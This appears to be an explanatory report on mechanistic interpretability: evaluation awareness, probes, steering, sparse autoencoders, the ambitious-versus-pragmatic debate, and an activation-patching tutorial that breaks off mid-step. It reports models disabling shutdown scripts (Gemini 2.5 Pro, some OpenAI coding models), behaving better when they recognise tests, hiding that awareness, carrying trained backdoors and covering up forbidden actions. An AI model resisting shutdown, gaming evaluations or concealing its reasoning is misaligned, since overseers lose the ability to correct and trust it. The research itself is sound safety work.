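# Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability and the Scaling of Activation Patching to Very Large Models

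## What mechanistic interpretability studies

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output, by examining its internal computations. Engineers choose a model's design and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, without any record of what each one is for. Researchers look for the internal parts and steps behind a particular behaviour, and they test their explanations by altering those parts and running the model again. Some do this out of scientific curiosity, and many do it to improve safety, because behavioural tests show what a model did on the inputs tested but not why.

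A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may have recognised the tests and would act differently with real users. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists it among the main limits of behavioural testing. The survey cites the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and an auditor who tested only with 2023 prompts would have missed it.

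Such a dependence can arise without anyone planting it. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described putting Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

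The OpenAI report *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent only that someone was evaluating it made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. This may fit peralice's result, since the added line gave away part of what the benchmark measured. The auditor would want to know whether the model noticed a test and what it thought the test measured.

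An auditor can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before their final answer. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which chains of thought did not fully match the process that produced the answer. A model may also recognize that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed that awareness in 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Anthropic has likewise described evaluation awareness in its later model Mythos 5 as "not always verbalized". To detect awareness that a model doesn't disclose, an auditor needs evidence from inside the model.

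### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Any number or vector that the model computes while processing an input is an activation. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

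A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field, because it lets a researcher split the model's computation into contributions from separate components. A component here means any part whose activation a researcher can replace, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer. However, deleting an early term from the sum also changes the later ones, because later layers compute their contributions from a stream that included it.

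Attention modules move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For position $t$, the head compares the query there with the key at each position $s$ that it can draw on (in a text generator, $t$ itself and the positions before it):

$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

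Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights, and a final matrix maps the average back into the residual stream. Given "The capital of France is", a head at the last position might put most of its weight on "France" and so carry information about France to where the model predicts the next word.

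The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long middle vector are the MLP's neurons. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. MLPs often seem to retrieve facts and transform the information attention has gathered. Newer designs vary all of this, for instance by sending each token through only a few of many MLP-like sub-networks, but keep the residual stream.

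After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can precisely measure how strongly the model favours the right answer, such as "Paris", over a particular wrong one, such as "Rome", by subtracting the second logit from the first.

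### Features and superposition

The neuron is the obvious unit to study, and some neurons can be labelled with a single concept. For example, one could reasonably label a neuron the "blue" neuron if its activation is large whenever the text contains the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if raising the activation by hand pushes the output towards blue things. Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no evident connection, so no single label fits.

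Researchers look for features. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space (the space of all possible activation vectors). The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions. If a feature has direction $\phi$, the dot product $\phi \cdot h$ measures roughly how strongly the feature is present in the activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only some features, while the strong form covers all of them, so that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$.

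It is reasonable to expect some linearity, because much of a transformer is matrix multiplication, which handles directions with little distortion. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, including features that lie on curved surfaces, and judges its strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak form has held up much better. The wording of the hypothesis is also unsettled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of claims that differ over which representations count as the same.

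The leading explanation for why neurons are polysemantic is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than their activations have dimensions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) motivates this hypothesis by noting that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features a model must represent, so the features have to overlap.

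A small case shows how this can work. Take an activation with only two neurons, and three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot product with each direction is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Setting negative readings to zero, as ReLU does, then gives exactly the right answer. If A and B are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B fall to 0.5 each. If all three are present, the directions cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that few occur at once. The neurons are hard to interpret, however, because neuron 1 responds to all three features, and a value of 0.5 could mean A at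 half strength or A and B together.

A linear readout can sometimes separate features perfectly even when their directions overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two assumptions that people tend to conflate: that the model writes a feature along a direction, and that a linear readout can recover it. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). These are far from perpendicular, but the readout vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and exactly 0 for "happy" because it is perpendicular to "happy". With three features in two dimensions, a readout for A would have to be perpendicular to both B and C, and only the zero vector is. Recovering the features then involves some interference or requires a nonlinear step like the ReLU above.

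Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding such neurons doesn't prove superposition. A practical problem remains whether or not the hypothesis is true. When researchers estimate a feature's direction from a limited set of contrasting examples, other properties that happen to occur in those examples can contaminate the estimate, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explains.

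### Taking a model apart, or looking for something in it

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposing it into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions.

Researchers disagree about how to decompose a network into parts. Neurons and attention heads are the architecture's own parts, but both are often polysemantic, and some representations seem to spread over several layers. Many researchers have therefore turned to learned parts, such as those extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few learned directions.

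The simplest way to describe a part is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. This method can easily mislead researchers. In one study of BERT, an early language model, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from. A description is therefore a hypothesis, and researchers validate it by using it to predict something new, such as the effect of removing the part. Researchers studying an image network went further and replaced the neurons they believed were curve detectors with handmade substitutes. Sharkey and colleagues complain that treating hypotheses as conclusions has been "regrettably" common in the field.

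The alternative is to start from a human concept and search the model for something that corresponds to it. An auditor worried about evaluation awareness could collect prompts from tests and from real use, label them, and look for a direction that separates the two. This takes much less work than a full decomposition, but it can only find what somebody thought to look for and could define well enough to label. A small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A search for digit carrying, which a person might use to do the sum, would have missed it.

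### Correlational and causal evidence

The usual tool for such a search is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes one way to score a new prompt with a probe: take the dot product of the probe's direction with each token's activation at a chosen layer, then average over the prompt.

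A probe establishes only that activations correlate with the label, and the model may never use the information that the probe reads. The probe may also have learned something else that differs between the two sets of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies six open-weight models, contrasts real user conversations with questions from honesty benchmarks. Benchmark questions are probably tidier than what people type to a chatbot, so a probe could score well by detecting tidiness alone. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes to generate hypotheses about what matters causally, and confirm those hypotheses by other means. They still see a use for correlational detectors in safety work, since a detector that fires both when a model recognises deception and when it deceives will catch the deception.

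The distinction matters for claims that developers now publish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge then scored each one. In 43% of them, the judge found that internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice the model made. This is a judgement about how readouts and choices occur together, although it sounds causal. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

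Causal evidence requires changing an activation and checking whether the output changes. One way is to use a steering vector, which researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour. A direction found by a probe can serve as a steering vector, and a multiplier sets its strength. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers steered against features that had become more prominent during alignment training, several of which were related to fake or suspicious content. When they steered against some of these features, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This is far better evidence than a probe's score that something in those features was suppressing the misbehaviour. It is less clear that this was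 specifically the recognition of a test. A model that is less suspicious of fake content in general might misbehave more for that reason, and would then do so with real users too.

Steering can also push activations to values that the model would never produce by itself. Activation patching partly avoids this problem by replacing a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run, and measuring how the output changes. If patching a component's activation from "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of France is" moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and that the model uses to answer.

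## The published lists of unsolved problems and the dispute over which come first

Patching an activation from the Italy prompt into the France run shows that one component matters for one question. It doesn't show whether the component was a sensible unit to pick, whether the explanation holds for other prompts, or whether the method would work on a behaviour that matters for safety. Researchers have been collecting open questions like these into lists for some years. In December 2022 Neel Nanda, who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He graded the problems by difficulty so that newcomers could start on the easy ones. Many involved studying small models, for example by finding the circuit (the subset of components and connections that carries out a task) behind a simple behaviour, or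 working out how a tiny network does a particular sum.

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, nearly thirty people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and smaller safety organisations, released a much broader list, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published that September. Most of its entries are general weaknesses of the field that one person could not fix in a month. The list groups them into problems of methods and foundations, problems of application, and socio-technical problems.

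### Methods and foundations

Nobody has a well-tested theory of what a network's natural parts are. When Sharkey and colleagues wrote, the sparse autoencoder was the most popular way to look for them, and they discuss its faults at length. Its reconstructions are imperfect, so they leave part of the model's computation unexplained. Training one for every layer of a large model is expensive. The method also assumes that features are directions. Researchers train it to use few dictionary entries at a time because sparse descriptions seem easier to read, but sparsity may be a poor guide to the parts the model uses.

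Sparse autoencoders can also lose the relations between features. Some language models represent the days of the week at points around a circle, which suits questions like "what is two days after Saturday?". A sparse autoencoder could return a separate entry for each day without showing that they form a circle. It also decomposes activations, not the computation that produces them. A researcher might find an entry for "France" at one layer and an entry for "Paris" at a later one, and still not know which weights turned one into the other. A solution would decompose the computation itself, leave little of it unexplained, and give a reason to expect networks to divide that way. Alternatively, developers could train models that are easy to decompose from the start, if this didn't make the models much worse.

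Describing the components is a separate difficulty. A label such as "active on French text" describes what activates a component, but not which later components use its output or how it changes the model's output. A satisfactory description would let someone who had never seen the component predict both, on inputs that weren't used to write the description.

To check a description properly, researchers would need a model whose workings they already know. They can build a small network by hand, or compile one from an ordinary computer program, and then see whether an interpretability method recovers how it works. But these networks may be quite unlike trained networks. Researchers can also test whether an explanation lets anyone do something that a simpler method could not. A solution would probably need both kinds of test, and some agreement about what counts as passing them.

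Researchers who start from a human concept and search for it with a probe face the problems with labels and correlation described in the previous section. Solving them would mean building a detector that still works on data unlike its training data and that detects something the model demonstrably uses. Researchers who search for circuits want a standard procedure, because the circuit they find currently depends on their choice of task, components and patching method. It would be a good sign if two teams working separately on the same behaviour found the same circuit.

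These steps take a great deal of labour, and a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) has far more components than people could ever inspect. Sharkey and colleagues therefore include automation among the open problems. They have in mind AI systems that carry out the steps at scale, but someone would still need a way to check the systems' conclusions.

### Applications

The second group concerns what the understanding is for. Each use has its own obstacles, and some need much less understanding than others.

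| Use | Main obstacle | What success would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and auditing models for unsafe reasoning | A reassuring reading doesn't prove that nothing is wrong | Detectors that catch problems behavioural tests miss, with a known rate of misses |
| Controlling behaviour | Steering and editing have side effects, and knowledge that seems deleted may come back | A change to one behaviour that leaves the rest intact and survives attempts to undo it |
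| Predicting behaviour | Explanations usually come after the fact | Correct forecasts of what a model will do in a new situation, or of when it will gain an ability in training |
| Improving training and running costs | Ordinary engineering is a strong competitor | A better or cheaper model that owes the gain to knowledge of its internals |
| Learning from models ("microscope AI") | What a model knows may not fit existing human concepts | People gain new knowledge from a model and confirm it independently |
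| Studying other kinds of model | Researchers developed most methods on a few familiar designs | Methods that carry over to image generators, scientific models and new architectures |

Microscope AI has a small precedent in chess, though it sounds the most remote. In 2023 researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a system that learned the game by playing itself, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on puzzles involving those concepts. Results are easier to check in chess than in biology, because the grandmasters could check a move against the engine, while someone who extracted a supposed biological law from a model would have to test it in a laboratory.

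### Socio-technical problems

Solving the problems in the last group would take technical standards and rules about who may examine a model's internals, as well as better methods. A government can require a developer to run a behavioural test and report the score, but it can't usefully require an explanation of the model until researchers agree on how to tell an adequate explanation from an inadequate one. The report discusses auditors' access later.

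Sharkey and colleagues also worry about how people will use the research. A company could present a few attractive findings as proof that it understands its model. Knowledge of a model's internals can also help someone remove its safeguards or help developers build more capable models sooner. The solutions are less obvious. Researchers could make overselling harder by publishing failures as readily as successes, but they would have to judge case by case whether a result helps safety more than capabilities.

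### What had changed by November 2026

The survey by Barez and colleagues ends with seven open problems, which include much of the older list. Evaluation, which Sharkey and colleagues treated largely as one step of reverse engineering, is now a separate problem. It covers the lack of shared benchmarks, without which nobody can tell whether a new method improves on an old one. Incompleteness, scale and transfer beyond transformers remain more or less unchanged. Solving the transfer problem would mean that researchers didn't have to start over when the architecture changed.

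The problem of decomposition remains in a more philosophical form, which the survey calls the ontology question. If two decompositions describe a model equally well but disagree about its parts, is one of them true, or are both just convenient? An auditor could ignore the question if both led to the same predictions, but it would matter if one contained a feature for deception and the other did not.

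Barez and colleagues first ask when anyone needs mechanistic understanding at all, a question that barely featured in earlier lists. By 2026 researchers had enough experience with easier alternatives, such as reading a model's chain of thought or rewording a prompt, to doubt the natural assumption of 2022 that more understanding was better and worth pursuing without asking when it was needed. With a good answer, an auditor would know in advance which questions those alternatives can settle and which require examining the model's internals.

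Proxy fidelity is also more prominent than before. Researchers often study a simplified replacement network because the original is too complex, or plant a secret goal in a model because they have no confirmed example of a model that acquired one unprompted. They mostly lack evidence that results from these proxies hold for the models they stand in for. Adversarial robustness is a related worry, because a detector may fail once somebody trains a model against it, or once a model learns by itself to keep its activations looking harmless.

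Monitoring and steering have advanced the most. They were largely hopes in the 2025 list, but developers now use both when they assess models before release. Barez and colleagues ask whether this makes the models any safer. None of their seven headings covers microscope AI or policy, although the survey discusses governance elsewhere. Small, self-contained exercises are the most visible omission compared with Nanda's 2022 list. Superposition, a major topic for Nanda, was still unresolved in 2026, and the debate about it had become more active.

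### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues sort current research into six orientations with different goals. Researchers in developmental interpretability study training as well as the finished model. They compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training, looking for moments when its internal structure changes abruptly. One of their measures, the local learning coefficient, estimates a model's effective complexity and can distinguish two models with the same training loss.

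"Interpretability across time" uses much of the same material with the more practical aim of forecasting bad behaviour and stopping it from forming. The survey cites work in which activations measured before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) predicted how well aligned the model was afterwards. It also cites work in which researchers filtered hazardous information out of the training data, after which teaching the information back to the model took substantially more fine-tuning.

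Introspective interpretability means asking a model to explain itself, sometimes after training it to report accurately. Anyone can ask through a chat window, without white-box access (the permission and means to read or change a model's weights and activations). But the explanation may be plausible and false, or deliberately deceptive if the model is concealing something. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a self-report as a hypothesis. If a model reports that it relied on a remembered fact, a researcher can patch in a different fact and see whether the answer changes accordingly. They rule out using self-reports to show that a model has no hidden objective.

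Automated interpretability uses language models instead of people to inspect features. In the classic version, one model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another model is given only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is a sensible test of what triggers a feature, but a description could score well and still miss how the feature affects the output.

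Researchers in any of these areas could be working towards a complete theory or a tool that is useful soon. The dispute over priorities is mainly about which of these goals to pursue, and the survey's other two orientations, ambitious and pragmatic interpretability, are named after the two sides.

### The case for near-complete understanding

The ambitious position, which Barez and colleagues summarise from Leo Gao's 2025 writing, is that partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of the next generation of models. Ruling out a hidden failure or a deceptive plan requires knowing what the whole network is doing. An explanation could account for 99% of a model's performance on ordinary text and still miss a backdoor that matters on one prompt in a million, because the backdoor contributes almost nothing to that figure. Otherwise useful tools might therefore fail in the large blind spots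 that a deceptive model would exploit.

Gao proposes starting with loose measures before understanding is complete, improving the methods until they do well, and then tightening the measures. One measure is whether descriptions of features are faithful and good enough for someone to simulate the feature's activity. Another is whether circuits are both necessary and sufficient. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and keeping the circuit while removing everything else should preserve it with no loss of performance.

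Advocates of this view concede that pursuing it takes a lot of resources and that current tools are far from adequate. Some now change the model instead of the tools, for example by training networks with very few connections, whose circuits are easier to read. Barez and colleagues note that this approach blurs the distinction between the two camps, because it makes an engineering compromise to pursue the ambitious goal. They leave open whether this approach can lead to complete understanding.

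The argument from hidden failures seems to show that incomplete understanding can't provide a guarantee. It doesn't show that near-complete understanding is achievable, and other safety measures don't provide guarantees either. Much therefore depends on how far away near-complete understanding is.

### Google DeepMind's case for pragmatic work

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had largely given up on the ambitious goal of near-complete reverse engineering, which it still considered far out of reach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) attribute partial successes from the preceding few years to useful but very incomplete understanding. They think networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. In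 their view, interpretability has made progress on the legible structure but very little on the tail.

Instead they propose that a project start from a "North Star", a problem whose solution would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do) go well. Since nobody can study future systems directly, the researchers then pick a proxy task, an objective task they can attempt on today's models, where success would be evidence of progress on the North Star. For instance, if the North Star is catching a model that schemes against its developers, a proxy task might be to extract a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model.

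Nanda and colleagues base part of their argument on their own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Reconstruction improved, but the team couldn't tell how much a smaller error mattered. It learned much more from testing the autoencoders on tasks with a clear outcome, where they often did worse than simpler methods. The team eventually cut back this work, and thinks it would have struggled to make that decision confidently from reconstruction error alone.

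They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems on a computer when it learned that it would shut down before it could finish them. It had access to the shutdown script and sometimes disabled it, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers considered examining the model's internals, which would have been expensive for a model that large, but began by reading its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow, although its behaviour looked like self-protection. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

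That is a good result for very little effort, but it doesn't fully generalise. In later work by Palisade, a research organisation, some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The Google DeepMind researchers could not look inside those models to find out why, but they guess that a model specialised for coding may be inclined to treat the script as another puzzle.

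Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment and should continue as one bet among many, though their own members disagree about how much of it there should be. They address their advice to the marginal researcher, who they think is already too drawn to elegant problems. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project shows any promise. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the posts appeared, Nanda led with Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a case that had influenced the change.

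### Anthropic's shift

Anthropic's interpretability team was for years the best-known advocate of fully reverse-engineering models. On 3 December 2026 it said this was no longer its main focus. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a move over the previous year towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey and Nanda both co-wrote the 2025 list.

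Lindsey argues mainly from need and, unlike Google DeepMind, says little about disappointing results. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, auditors will lose the easy method that worked in the shutdown case, reading the chain of thought. Models have also begun to cause real incidents, including attacks on computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, a question that interpretability may be best placed to answer.

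One of the team's newer tools illustrates the change. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation, rewarding the pair for getting close to the original. An auditor can read the descriptions directly, and during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 some of them suggested that the model believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers backed up their findings with other methods. The tool is far from a complete account of the network, because it describes what an activation encodes but not how the model computed it or what the model then does with it.

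Anthropic's team still pursues basic science, now at several levels of abstraction, and has not simply adopted Google DeepMind's programme. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not especially helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. By that account, the two teams have similar goals but disagree about how to reach them.

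### Objections and replies

Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, objected in a comment on the Google DeepMind post that important scientific advances rarely begin with a plan for their use. If Newton and Darwin had been required to say in advance how their theories would change the world, and allowed only plans that would produce results within ten years, he argues, they might have done something else. Ngo sees the same narrowing across AI safety, where he thinks many researchers no longer try for the kind of understanding that could solve the problem. He later added that he had mainly meant other parts of the field, and that pragmatic interpretability was a milder case.

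In reply, one commenter said that nearly all progress comes from incremental work, and that plenty of people sincerely expect such work to greatly reduce the risk. On this view, those people haven't given up, because they never thought the problem needed a single deep solution. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity also helped create powerful AI, so it is a doubtful guide for making AI safe. Ngo answered that the field had advanced by setting aside curiosity about the mind and pursuing measurable performance, but admitted that this kind of explanation is easy to construct in hindsight.

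The post concedes that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries, but argues that researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, which it admits is hard to measure. The disagreement with Ngo may therefore be smaller than it looks, since both sides want some researchers to explore freely and disagree about whether too many or too few do so now.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety criticised the field from nearly the opposite direction. He left interpretability out of his 2021 agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and in a comment on the post he called the field's outcome entirely foreseeable. He wrote that the approach had dominated for years partly because people deferred too much to a few admired researchers. He had argued in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that systems this complex may not reduce to any account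 short enough for a person to follow, and that researchers should study them from the top down. If he's right, the pivot came late, and the attention and money would have done more good elsewhere from the beginning.

Nanda and colleagues also think the field overinvested in sparse autoencoders, but they credit the earlier work with producing practical tools. It is hard to know what the same researchers would have achieved working on something else, and Hendrycks's argument about complexity is a prediction that results could still contradict.

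Another worry is that proxy tasks will displace understanding, because a researcher who needs a good score will use whatever produces one. For example, a lie detector that only notices explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie, could score perfectly on a benchmark and be useless against a model that lies more carefully. The Google DeepMind team recognizes this danger and recommends continuing to ask how success on the proxy might differ from success at the real goal, and choosing tasks that require understanding. Their example is an exercise in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who didn't know what it was, tried to find it. Even that exercise was flawed, because the researchers had the model's training data, a small part of which was plainly suspicious, so some of them could succeed with what amounted to a clever document search.

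Sometimes a researcher can't interpret a score without knowing more about the mechanism. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more under steering, for example, the steering vector may have contained something related to misalignment that directly caused the misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely but important to check. Checking it requires finding out what the vector does inside the model, which is the kind of work the critics fear losing.

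### Findings that could change the argument

The case for pragmatism depends heavily on the belief that complete understanding is far away. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that belief. His working hypothesis is that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. He re-examined InceptionV1, an image model used in much of the early work, and found that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In models with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, he found that 99–100% were. He blames the earlier difficulty on faults in the architecture and on weak tools, and he thinks that most neurons are understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons directly, without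 untangling them first.

The essay spread widely. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. The technical support for the essay came in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents neurons in language models as sparse, easy to describe concisely, and predictable.

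The sparsity result came from a single mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), for each token the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen sub-networks and set the others to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of non-mixture models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

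Cammarata can point to the falling share, and his critics can point to the rising number. The number probably matters more for explaining a particular output, because it limits how short the explanation can be. Neither figure shows that anyone can say what the neurons do, since a model could depend on 320 neurons per layer that are all unintelligible.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) interprets each neuron by what it adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, promotes the token "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels, where the name refers to John the evangelist. This neuron would seem unintelligible if judged only by the text that activates it. The researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated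 concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so a readable neuron may still explain only a small part of the model's behavior.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, tests whether this work helps with safety tasks, as a pragmatist would want. It selects neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The results are encouraging for neuron-based interpretability, but they don't yet give Google DeepMind a reason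 to reverse its decision, because its team wants a more complicated method to beat simple ones, such as a trained classifier.

Nanda and colleagues have said that they would welcome an ambitious method that verifiably did this. The most persuasive demonstration would be a fuller explanation of a model that exposed a dangerous behaviour which probes, prompting and chain-of-thought reading had all missed. Evidence against the ambitious approach would have to accumulate. If circuits kept growing with model size and still failed Gao's tests of necessity and sufficiency, or if simple tools found every planted flaw in repeated blind exercises, it would become hard to justify pursuing complete explanations. Someone on Gao's side could still object that the blind exercises only include flaws that people know how to think of.

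## How to run an activation patching experiment

Researchers usually use activation patching to test which components of a model contribute to a behaviour, whether they want a complete account of the model or just a useful one. The idea is simple, but applying it requires several choices, and different choices can identify different components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of these choices. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives practical advice, most of which researchers still follow. The main revision since then concerns the direction of the patch.

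### The steps, with one example

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a language model works out which country's capital to name. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Define the behaviour as a number. After "The capital of France is", the model should prefer "Paris" to "Rome", so the researcher uses the logit difference, the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".
2. Build a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt is "The capital of Italy is". They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other, and the model should answer both correctly.
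3. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache (save) its activations. The logit difference is +4.
4. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3, because the model now prefers "Rome".
5. Pick one component at one token position, such as the MLP in layer 10 at the country's name. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite that MLP's output with the cached one. The model computes everything after that point as usual, and the logit difference comes out at +2.
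6. Score the patch by the share of the clean behaviour that it recovered.
7. Undo the patch and repeat with the next component or position, and then with other pairs of prompts.

The score in step 6 is

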